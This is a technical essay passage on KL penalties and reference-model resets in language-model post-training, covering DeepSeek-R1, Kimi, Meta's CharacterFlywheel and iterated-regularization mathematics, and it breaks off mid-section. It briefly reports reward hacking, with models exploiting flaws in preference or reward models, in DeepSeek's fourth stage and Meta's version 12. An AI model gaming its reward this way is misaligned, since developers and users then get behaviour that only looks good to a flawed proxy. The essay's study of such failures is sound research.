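The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps, each covering about 205,000 answers. In the last period, the penalty measured distance from the model at step 10,000, so it did not count any changes from the first 10,000 steps. Over the whole run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

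DeepSeek's researchers update the reference model periodically to balance exploration against training stability. They write in a supplement that training a reasoning model can take thousands of steps, and that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference.

PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up over the response. The researchers think this may discourage long reasoning, which is one reason they prefer GRPO's separate KL term.

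The penalty was weak even between resets. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.001, the limit of $R/\beta$ is 1,000 nats. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. If one answer in 16 is right, the weight roughly quadruples.

R1 itself went through four stages:

1. **SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples.** R1-Zero wrote solutions, and filters kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. This stage has no KL penalty.
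2. **Reinforcement learning.** The KL coefficient was again 0.001 and the reset interval again 400 steps. DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in one language.
3. **A second round of SFT.** The data combined filtered samples of reasoning with other material, such as writing. This stage has no KL penalty either.
4. **More reinforcement learning.** This stage kept most of the earlier settings and lasted 1,700 steps. Rewards from preference models came in only for the last 400.

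Clipping did little to restrain the policy in the second stage. The clip setting $\varepsilon$ was 10, which allowed probability ratios from −9 to 11, compared with the common range of 0.8 to 1.2. A ratio can't be negative, so only the upper limit could apply, and only when an update had made an output more than 11 times as likely as when it was sampled. DeepSeek's researchers say that a lower setting would cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

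In the fourth stage, they found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward, so they kept that part short. If the reference model was still reset every 400 steps, the last reset came at step 1,600, after 300 steps of preference training. For the final 100 steps, the penalty would then have kept the policy close to a model that had already learned from those rewards.

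### Pipelines that keep moving the reference

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI describe a reinforcement learning algorithm that resets the reference model to the current model $\pi_t$ at the start of each iteration. They also reset the optimizer each time, because changing the reference changes the optimization problem.

Their loss comes directly from the exponential tilt. At the optimum of one iteration, $r-\beta\log Z=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$ for every response. Du and colleagues train the model to satisfy this equation by minimizing the squared error

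$$\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The average reward of the sampled responses replaces $\beta\log Z$. The gradient makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and pulls the log-ratio back toward zero.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes several post-training stages for K2, Moonshot's next model, which has a trillion parameters. In one stage, the model learns from real and simulated environments together. The reinforcement learning uses the k1.5 method and adds a next-token loss on hand-selected examples to prevent forgetting. This loss resembles InstructGPT's extra term, which uses general pretraining text instead.

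*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) places both Kimi models in one family of algorithms, along with versions of two newer methods, OAPL and KARL. It describes the Kimi procedure as two nested loops, in which the outer loop moves to a new $\pi_t$ and the inner loop takes several gradient steps. One variant it analyzes has stronger regularization and therefore needs more outer iterations. A larger regularization coefficient can thus lead to more, smaller steps rather than a final model closer to its starting point.

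Meta gradually replaces the reference model in the pipeline behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) start with SFT on Llama 3.1 70B, then run DPO on a small set of preferences, mainly as a quick fix for safety and style, and then online reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the reference is an exponential moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints. The initial checkpoint's share shrinks with every update, as it does under TR-DPO's soft rule. The rate depends on the averaging weight, which Nie and colleagues do not give when they define the loss.

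Meta developed 15 versions of this model. In each development cycle, it trained "a new chat model" on updated data, so each version seems to have restarted from Llama 3.1, though the wording is not conclusive. If so, the parameter changes do not accumulate across versions, and the earlier versions influence the latest one through data and reward models.

After a failed release, Meta adopted a limit on the reward score. Version 12 beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic according to the reward model, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a live test, one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and they now try to keep the win rate below 65%. This limit might catch some of the same failures as a KL limit, but a model can change a lot without affecting its win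 rate.

### A corrected penalty, and none at all

GRPO estimates its KL penalty from sampled tokens. Let $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models. The estimate is

$$\rho-\log\rho-1.$$

This estimate is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from the current model is the KL divergence, because $\rho$ averages to 1. But training uses the estimate's gradient, which can be wrong even when the average value is correct. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies this as a source of instability in the formula, which DeepSeek had also used for R1.

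For a single token, differentiating the estimate with respect to the token's log-probability gives $1-\rho$. If the token is now 1,000 times less likely than under the reference model, the result is −999, which pushes its probability up very strongly. If it is 1,000 times more likely, the result is only 0.999. In the true gradient of the penalty, the corresponding weights are the log-ratios themselves, −6.9 and 6.9. Averaged over the current model's samples, the uncorrected version gives the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the current one. It therefore puts little pressure on a model that has started to favor responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, which the usual penalty is meant to discourage.

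DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimate by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that generated the data. The weight on a token's log-probability then becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The huge weights disappear, and samples from a slightly older model no longer bias the gradient.

DeepSeek's same loss also excludes a response with a negative advantage if the current model has moved too far from the model that generated it. This divergence check keeps stale data from disrupting training, but it doesn't measure distance from the pretrained model.

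DeepSeek also found that the best strength of the KL penalty varied by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* writes the objective in terms of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ but does not identify the reference model or give the value of $\beta$.

Zhipu and the Allen Institute for AI reportedly dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when training GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, respectively, so this stage needed no reference model. Without the penalty, how far a model moves depends on the reward, the learning rate, the number of steps and how much clipping restrains the updates.

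### How stages without a KL penalty move a model

In SFT, the earlier model only supplies the initial parameters. More epochs or a higher learning rate can move the model further from them, and no term in the loss penalizes that distance.

If the examples are filtered samples from the model itself, we can work out how far away the target is. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt pass the filter. Among the responses that pass, each is $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the filtered distribution lies

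$$\log\frac{1}{p}$$

nats from the original. If 1% pass, that is 4.6 nats. Keeping the top 1% of responses by reward gives the same figure. This is the result of a KL-regularized stage as $\beta$ goes to zero: with a 1% success rate and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum in the earlier example was already 4.56 nats away. Filtering therefore makes as large a change as the filter demands, and the change is largest on prompts where the model rarely succeeds.

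The formula describes the training target, but the trained network may stop short of it, or memorize the particular samples and move further. The formula also fails if another model wrote the examples or people edited them, because those examples need not be likely under the model that learns from them. R1's first SFT stage used rewritten reasoning, Llama 2's smaller models learned from the 70B model, and Nie and colleagues drew samples from a pool that included 405-billion-parameter models. A model that learns to always give an answer it used to give once in a billion times has moved 20.7 nats on that prompt.

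Distillation can pass on the effects of a long reinforcement learning run in the same way. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming, search and other areas, all from the same pretrained checkpoint. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A KL penalty in a specialist's run would have limited how far that specialist moved, but the final model learned from the specialists' outputs without a KL penalty. Models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. So the final model could acquire most of the specialists' gains without any stage measuring how far it moved in the process.

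In this design, the specialists started from a pretrained checkpoint, not from the previous release's finished model, so they did not inherit that model's post-training weight changes. But DeepSeek had first trained the pretrained model on roughly another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. Distance from "the pretrained model" can therefore be measured from different models for two releases in the same family.

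Weight merging changes a model without any training. Meta averaged parameters for Llama 3, and Du and colleagues averaged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, to get good answers in fewer tokens. They also tried SFT on the shortest correct samples. Averaging parameters can produce behavior that neither model had, because it doesn't average the models' probabilities. For example, a toy model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, might answer "yes" with probability $\sigma(uv)$. With parameters (4, 0) or (0, 4), it answers yes half the time. The average, (2, 2), answers yes 98% of the time, and its KL from each original is 0.60 nats. Averaging models from closely related runs usually works much better than this, but developers have to test the result because averaging doesn't limit KL.

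### What developers disclose

The table shows where each penalized reinforcement learning stage began and what it used as its reference.

| Pipeline | Starting checkpoint for RL | Reference model | KL coefficient | Steps without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT model | SFT model | $\beta$ | SFT |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Context-distilled model, again in each round | Initial policy | 0.001 | Context distillation |
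| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained model | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps | 0.001 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage | SFT model | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps | 0.001 | SFT before and after |
| Kimi k1.5 | Current model in each iteration | Current model in each iteration | $\beta$ | SFT on shortest correct samples, weight averaging |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Model trained on specialists' data | Generic $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Varies by domain, sometimes zero | Distillation from specialists |
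| CharacterFlywheel | Model after SFT and DPO | Moving average of checkpoints | $\beta$ | SFT, including filtered samples |

A plain $\beta$ in the table stands for a coefficient whose value does not appear in the account above.

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published their training objectives and reference models. Neither they nor Google disclose these for their current flagship models. Outsiders don't know how many post-training stages these models go through, which checkpoint each stage starts from, or whether the stages have a KL penalty. If there is a penalty, outsiders also don't know its coefficient, its reference model, or whether the reference changes during a run.

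Outsiders can't fill this gap by measuring the distance themselves. They would need samples from the finished model and the probability of each sample under both the finished and pretrained models, and these companies do not release the pretrained versions of their flagship models. But DeepSeek has released the weights of both R1 and V3-Base, so anyone with enough computing power can measure the distance between them.

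## Is a chain of KL-regularized stages still a Bayesian update of the pretrained model?

At its exact optimum, one KL-regularized stage multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalizes, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update. If every stage uses the previous stage's result as its reference, the final model's probabilities are the pretrained model's multiplied by the product of these factors and renormalized, so the result keeps the form of a Bayesian update after any number of stages. Whether the combined factor represents evidence depends on whether each stage uses a new reward or repeats an old one.

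### How the tilts combine

Suppose stage $t$ has reward $r_t$, coefficient $\beta_t$ and reference $\pi_{t-1}$, and reaches its optimum:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta_t}\right).$$

Substituting the same expression for $\pi_{t-1}$, then for $\pi_{t-2}$, and so on down to the pretrained model gives

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta_t}\right).$$

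The normalizing constants depend only on the prompt, so they do not affect the relative odds of two responses. The order of the stages does not matter either, because a sum is the same in any order.

If the reward is the same throughout, the chain has the same optimum as a single stage whose coefficient satisfies $1/\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_t 1/\beta_t$. Stages at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 are equivalent to one stage at 0.025, a weaker penalty than any of the three. If all $T$ stages use the same $\beta$, the effective coefficient is $\beta/T$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result.

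Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, which earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With $\beta=1$ and a reset after every round, the exact optima are:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| After one round | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
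| After two rounds | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 |
| After three rounds | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 |
| After four rounds | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 |

With a fixed reference, further rounds would leave the model at the one-round figures. With resets, each round multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so four rounds raise them from 1:90 to 33:1.

B's probability rises for two rounds and then falls, although its reward never changes. A response gains probability in a round only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z_t$, a kind of average of the current model's rewards that gives extra weight to high ones. This threshold rises as the model improves, and in round three it reaches 1.16, which is above B's reward. A good answer that is not the best can therefore gain probability in early rounds and lose it in later ones.

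### New evidence or the same evidence again

A chain of stages with resets has the same structure as a doctor updating on one test result and then on another, using the first posterior as the second prior. The doctor reaches the same final posterior as by updating on both results at once, provided the two tests' errors are independent given the patient's condition.

Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes none of them positive, as the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues requires. A reviewer then finds A satisfactory with probability 0.14, B with 0.37, and C always. Updating the pretrained probabilities on one approval gives the one-round row of the table, and updating on approvals from four independent reviewers gives the four-round row. Four rounds of training on a single reviewer's approval also give the four-round row, but that one approval justifies only the first update.

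Stages with different aims, such as writing correct code and then keeping a polite tone, can amount to ordinary sequential updating, but the independence condition still matters. If two reward models learned from the same raters, and those raters liked long answers too much, the chain counts that bias twice.

Iterative RLHF is a less obvious case because developers collect new comparisons in every round. These comparisons are new evidence about the same preferences, so a Bayesian would pool them into a better estimate of the reward and tilt the original model once. Anthropic's 2022 procedure resembles this because it pools comparisons and starts fresh in each round. A procedure that instead continues from the latest model and resets the reference tilts the model again, using a new estimate of the same reward.

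Setting $\beta$ below 1 can count evidence more than once within a single stage, even without resets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\exp(r(a)-r(b))$ is the odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. At $\beta=1$, one stage multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by this amount. At $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by the tenth power of this amount, as if ten independent people had all chosen $a$. A 60% preference, with odds of 1.5, becomes a factor of 58. After ten such rounds with resets, the factor is about $4\times10^{17}$. With a fixed reference, a developer can tell the weight of the evidence from $\beta$, but with resets it also depends on the number of rounds, which the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

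A reward that comes from the model itself can make the repetition exact. In DICE, the method of Chen and colleagues, the reward is the implicit reward from the previous round. Without the length penalty and the original preference pairs, the exact optimum is

$$\pi_t\propto\pi_{t-1}\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}},$$

so every round repeats the previous round's tilt and adds nothing new.

As the number of rounds $T$ grows, $\beta/T$ approaches zero and nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses that the pretrained model could produce. This is close to the collapse under pure reward maximization, except that responses tied for the highest reward keep the same odds relative to one another as in the pretrained model.

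With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this limit is the pretrained model conditioned on the answer being right. That is a Bayesian posterior given certainty that the answer is correct, so the Bayesian interpretation largely holds even when the reward is counted repeatedly, provided the checker is never wrong. With a graded reward, the limit excludes every response below the top score, however good, and a learned reward model may give its top score to a response by mistake.

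### The penalty as a step size

Resetting the reference makes the chain a case of mirror descent, a standard optimization method. Ordinary gradient ascent chooses its next point by weighing the expected gain against the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent replaces squared distance with a measure that suits the problem. For probability distributions this is usually the KL divergence, and the step becomes

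$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is exactly a KL-regularized stage with a reset reference. A larger $\beta$ makes each step smaller, but the steps still lead toward the maximum reward.

The equivalence with a single stage at $\beta/T$ also shows how fast they get there. Let $p$ be the pretrained model's total probability of giving one of the best responses. The pretrained model conditioned on those responses is $\log(1/p)$ nats from where it started. Since $\pi_T$ must do at least as well on the regularized objective as that conditioned model,

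$$r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

In the example, this limits the shortfall after four rounds to 1.15, and the actual shortfall is 0.19. Apart from ties, the pretrained model affects only how many rounds the chain needs.

*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence for a version of PPO that penalizes the KL divergence from the latest policy. It covers general reinforcement learning, where an action can affect later rewards, so an estimate of all future reward replaces $r$. Each step in a run of $K$ steps has a coefficient of $\beta\sqrt K$. The tilts add up, giving the final policy an effective coefficient of $\beta/\sqrt K$. In a run of 100 steps, for example, each step has a coefficient of $10\beta$, but the total tilt equals that of a single step with a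 coefficient of $\beta/10$. A longer run can therefore end with a larger total tilt even though the penalty at every step is stronger. The policy approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$. The proof allows for approximation errors in each step, but it assumes very wide two-layer networks and a uniform starting policy, so it does not transfer directly to language models.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, apply the same idea to iterative DPO, using the choice of reference to control the amount of regularization. Keeping the SFT model as the reference solves the KL-regularized problem around that model. Updating the reference every round limits how far the model moves in each round but, they say, optimizes the unregularized reward. That is true only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. After $T$ rounds,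 the exact optimum still solves a regularized problem, with coefficient $\beta/T$.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model over three rounds to solve math problems with a Python interpreter, using pairs of right and wrong solutions. With $\beta=0.1$, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems rose from 77.5% for the SFT model to 79.9% with the fixed reference and 83.9% with the updated one. However, under the composition rule, the run with the updated reference had an effective coefficient of 0.033, so the two runs differed in total regularization as well as in their reference models.

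Another of their runs used $\beta=0.5$ and an updated reference, which gives an effective coefficient of 0.167 after three rounds, a stronger penalty than the fixed-reference run's 0.1. At the exact optima, this run should earn less reward than the fixed-reference run. Yet it reached 82.8% on GSM8K, almost three points more, and also scored higher on MATH, a harder set of problems. These are test accuracies from a small comparison, but they suggest that the position of the optimum did not determine the results.

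### Does a reset stop KL from accumulating?

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, argue that resetting the reference has the opposite effect on total distance. They train image-describing models not to invent details, using easy preference pairs first, then medium, then hard ones. The model from each stage becomes the reference for the next, which they say prevents "cross-stage KL accumulation".

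They argue that the KL divergence is zero when a stage begins because the current model and the new reference are identical, but this is true of any model compared with itself. Just before this step, they derive the composition rule for their own method, which adds the rewards of all stages together in a tilt of the starting model $\pi_0$, so the effects of the stages accumulate. In the three-answer example, the measured KL at the start of round three is zero, although the model is already 0.92 nats from the pretrained model. Resetting the reference prevents the penalty from accumulating but doesn't change the model's distance from the pretrained model.

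Li and colleagues have a better argument for resets. With a fixed reference, pairs with large margins lose their influence on the DPO loss, so later stages may learn little. But that loss of influence also restrains the model from moving away from the original reference, and a reset removes this restraint to speed up learning.

The composition rule also gives no reason to train on easy pairs first. If each stage's reward is fixed in advance and each stage reaches its optimum, training from hard to easy produces the same model. Li and colleagues report that the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 56.0% to 21.4% over the three stages for one 7-billion-parameter model. The order could have contributed to this drop only if the stages fell short of their optima or the order changed what the model learned from each dataset.

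### Where the derivation fails

**Unconverged stages.** DeepSeek-R1-Zero's penalty was so weak that the exact optimum of the first 400 steps would correctly answer almost every training question the pretrained model had any realistic chance of solving. DeepSeek kept training for another 25 reference periods, presumably because the model was still improving. In a run like this, the model never reaches the point described by $\beta/T$, and where it ends up depends on the number and size of the gradient steps.

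When an answer key labels the pairs, DPO has no finite optimum, because the right solution wins every comparison and the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, for any $\beta$. Xiong and colleagues trained on such pairs and usually found their best checkpoint after 150 to 600 steps. This may be why the coefficients predicted their results so poorly. Ackermann and colleagues, who used a learned reward model, found that resets scored about the same as a correspondingly smaller $\beta$ on the trained reward, but not on the reward it was a proxy for.

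Resetting the reference after each round can also make errors persist. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the first round happens to shift the odds to 3 to 1. With a fixed reference, the next round's optimum is 1 to 1 again. After a reset, it is 3 to 1, because the reference now contains the error. Random errors in later rounds can add to the imbalance until one answer disappears, even though the reward never favored either. Xiong and colleagues saw the diversity of their model's solutions fall quickly and attributed this to the updated reference. Drawing ten of the 30 solutions to each problem from the previous round's model raised final accuracy on MATH from 49.5% to 51.2%.

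According to the formula, three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ can make a one-in-a-trillion answer the most likely one, if it is the only right answer. In practice, 30 samples will almost never include that answer, so training has nothing to reinforce. Xiong and colleagues found that their trained models solved more problems than the SFT model when given a few attempts at each, but about the same share when given more than 16. They concluded that training had brought out knowledge the model already had. The starting model therefore limits a real chain more tightly than the formula suggests.

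The composition rule applies to each prompt separately. Xiong and colleagues divided their 60,000 training prompts into three sets, one per round, so each prompt received only one direct tilt. Any accumulation on a prompt had to come from what the model learned on other prompts, and the formula does not determine how much carries over.

The exact optimum of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the distribution of the training data, and the starting model does not appear in it. An SFT stage that fully reached this optimum would remove $\pi_0$ from the formula, and later stages would update the data distribution instead of $\pi_0$. In practice, the pretrained model still matters through the initial parameters, but no likelihood factor describes that influence.

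SFT on filtered samples from the model itself is an exception, because its target is the model conditioned on passing the filter.

We can always describe any other SFT stage as a tilt too, by defining a reward afterwards. If two models both give every response some probability, then the reward $r=\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}/\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$ turns the old model into the new one exactly. By this standard, every post-trained model is a Bayesian update of its pretrained model, even if its post-training data was random text. The Bayesian account is informative only if the reward, and its weight as evidence, come from somewhere other than the finished model.

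If the network cannot represent the posterior, the $\beta/T$ equivalence can fail completely. Suppose a toy model writes two letters, each A or B, and must choose them independently. It starts with all four pairs equally likely, and the reward is 1 if the letters match and 0 otherwise. At $\beta=1$, the starting model is already the best one, because making either letter more predictable would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. The reference therefore never changes, and four rounds with resets have no effect. A single round at $\beta=0.25$ should be equivalent, but its best solution produces one matching pair, say AA, 96% of the time. The unrestricted optimum would produce AA and BB 49% of the time each. A language model can represent this dependence, since each token depends on the earlier ones, but it is limited by having to use the same parameters for every prompt.

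If the reward depends on the current model, the tilts from $T$ stages need not add up to $T$ times the first one. With the self-reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* and $\beta=1$, the log-odds between two responses grow by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ rounds without any outside evidence.

Fixed rewards from different stages can cancel each other. In the three-answer example, one round with the original rewards followed by one with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 restores the pretrained probabilities exactly. More often, one reward outweighs the other, and the coefficients help determine which. Suppose a safety stage scores refusing a certain request 2 points above complying, with $\beta=0.2$, and a later helpfulness stage scores complying 1 point above refusing, with $\beta=0.05$. The first stage multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{10}$, and the second divides them by $e^{20}$. The final odds of complying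 are about 22,000 times what they were in the pretrained model, even though the safety reward had the larger gap in points. A developer who trained on both rewards in one stage would have to choose their relative weight, whereas in a chain it depends on two coefficients that may have been tuned separately.

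## Do limits on each stage's KL bound the total distance?

Limits on each stage's KL do not generally bound the total distance, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Every stage can end within a fraction of a nat of the model before it, and the finished model can still be hundreds of nats from the pretrained one. Some bounds on the total do hold, but they require more than a limit on each stage's average KL, and for language models they are often too large to be useful.

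### Two small steps and one large distance

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going straight from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. If KL obeyed it, a developer could add up the KL from each stage and be sure that the KL between the pretrained and final models was no larger than that sum.

Two outcomes are enough to break it. Suppose a response either has some feature or lacks it. The pretrained model $\pi_0$ produces the feature with probability $e^{-1000}$, the model $\pi_1$ after stage one with probability 0.001, and the model $\pi_2$ after stage two with probability 0.5. The first stage's KL is

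$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{e^{-1000}}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1-e^{-1000}}\approx 0.99\text{ nats},$$

and the same calculation gives 2.76 nats for the second, so the two sum to 3.75. The distance from the pretrained model to the final one is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{e^{-1000}}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{1-e^{-1000}}\approx 499\text{ nats}.$$

Stage one raised the feature's log-probability by 993 nats. This added only about 1 nat to that stage's KL, because KL averages over the new model's responses and only one in a thousand of those has the feature. Stage two then made the feature common, which is a modest change when measured from $\pi_1$. Half of the final model's responses have the feature, so the 993-nat increase has a weight of one half in the final model's KL from the pretrained model, far more than in either stage's KL.

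A probability of $e^{-1000}$ is not unusual for a language model. A particular thousand-token passage has that probability if its tokens average one nat each. The effect also appears with less extreme probabilities. If the feature's probability goes from one in a billion to 1% and then to 50%, the two stages have KLs of 0.15 and 1.61 nats, but the KL between the first and last models is 9.67 nats.

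Tighter limits on each stage's KL still don't bound the total distance. If the feature's probability starts at $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and one stage raises it to one in a hundred million and the next to 0.0009, each stage's KL is less than 0.01 nats, but the total is about 900 nats. Whatever positive limits the developer sets, a sufficiently rare feature can make the total arbitrarily large, so no formula that uses only the stages' KL figures can bound it.

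The first stage would also be hard to notice in a training log. Developers estimate KL from sampled responses. With 512 responses from $\pi_1$ per batch, as in R1-Zero's training, about 60% of batches would contain no response with the feature, and their average log-ratio would be almost exactly zero. In a batch with one such response, the average would be 1.9 nats. The estimate is right when averaged over many batches, but a developer might mistake an occasional spike for noise.

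### What separates the total from the sum

The log-ratio between the final model and the pretrained one splits into the two stages' log-ratios:

$$\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_0}=\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

Averaging over responses from $\pi_2$ turns the left side into the total distance and the first term on the right into stage two's KL. The last term is almost stage one's KL, except that the average runs over $\pi_2$'s responses instead of $\pi_1$'s. If stage one reached its exact optimum, then $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)=r_1/\beta_1-\log Z_1$. The constant $\log Z_1$ cancels when we take the difference between the two averages, which leaves

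$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1]}{\beta_1}.$$

The total therefore exceeds the sum exactly when stage two raises the first stage's reward further. The derivation holds for any stage-two method, including reinforcement learning, SFT and weight merging.

In the three-answer example, where four rounds with $\beta=1$ train on the same reward and reset the reference each time, the gap grows quickly:

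| Round | KL from the previous model | Sum of stages so far | KL from $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 3.67 |

Round four added 1.19 nats to the KL from the pretrained model, although its per-stage KL was half that of round three, which made the run look as if it was settling down.

With a repeated reward the total can never fall below the sum, and we can put a floor under the difference. At the optimum of a round, the new model scores at least as well on the regularized objective as its reference, so the average reward rises by at least $\beta$ times that round's KL. Putting these gains into the identity for $T$ rounds with the same $\beta$ gives

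$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_0)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t-1}).$$

In idealized iterative training, every round reaches its optimum for one unchanging reward. Ten such rounds of 0.1 nats each leave the model at least 5.5 nats from where it started, although the rounds sum to 1 nat.

If the stages have different aims, the extra term can have either sign. A stage that trains for politeness may leave accuracy unchanged, and then the distances add. It may also lower accuracy, and then the total is less than the sum. In the extreme case, the second stage undoes the first, as happens in the three-answer example when the rewards are reversed. Those two rounds move the model 0.12 and 0.09 nats, but the total distance is zero.

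Most real stages stop before their optimum, but the identity still holds if we replace $r_1/\beta_1$ with the log-ratio $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. The total distance is then more than the sum of the two stages' KLs if stage two shifts probability toward the responses that stage one made more likely. DICE takes its reward mainly from the previous round's log-ratio, so this happens whenever a round of DICE raises that reward.

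### The Pythagorean inequality

The identity is closely related to a result that goes back to the mathematician Imre Csiszár. Take a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and let $\pi_1$ be the member closest to $\pi_0$ in KL. Then for every $\pi_2$ in the set,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_0).$$

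*Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it in this form and calls it the Pythagoras theorem for KL divergence. The name makes sense if we think of KL as a squared length. In a right triangle, the square of the longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two sides. If the angle between those two sides is wider than a right angle, the square of the longest side is larger than that sum.

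A KL-regularized stage fits this description. The distributions whose average reward is at least as high as that of the optimum $\pi_1$ form a convex set, and $\pi_1$ is the closest of them to $\pi_0$, since anything closer with as much reward would have scored higher on the objective. So if the next stage preserves this average reward, the total KL from $\pi_0$ is at least the sum of the two stages' KLs. This reverses the triangle inequality, and it applies when the pipeline works as developers hope, with each stage keeping the gains of earlier ones.

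With a pass-or-fail reward, the two sides can be equal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that, among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning favors those closest to the starting model. In a simplified setting, they prove that policy gradient methods converge to the closest one even without a KL penalty. For a reward of 1 or 0, that policy is the starting model conditioned on success. If the starting model's success rate is $p$, the policy's KL from it is $\log(1/p)$ nats. Conditioning raises the log-probability of every successful response by this same amount, so if a later stage keeps every response successful, the total KL from the starting model is exactly $\log(1/p)$ plus the later stage's own KL.

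KL distances also add up under filtering. If a model is trained in three stages, each time on the current model's responses that pass a new filter, and 1% pass each time, then each stage's exact target is 4.6 nats from the previous one, and the last is 13.8 nats from the original model. No other distribution whose responses all pass the three filters is closer to the original, so training in three stages moves the target no farther than necessary.

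### Steps that line up, cross or cancel

Gaussian distributions show how much the directions of the steps matter. Suppose each model is a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and training only moves its mean. The KL between two of them is

$$\frac{|\mu-\mu'|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

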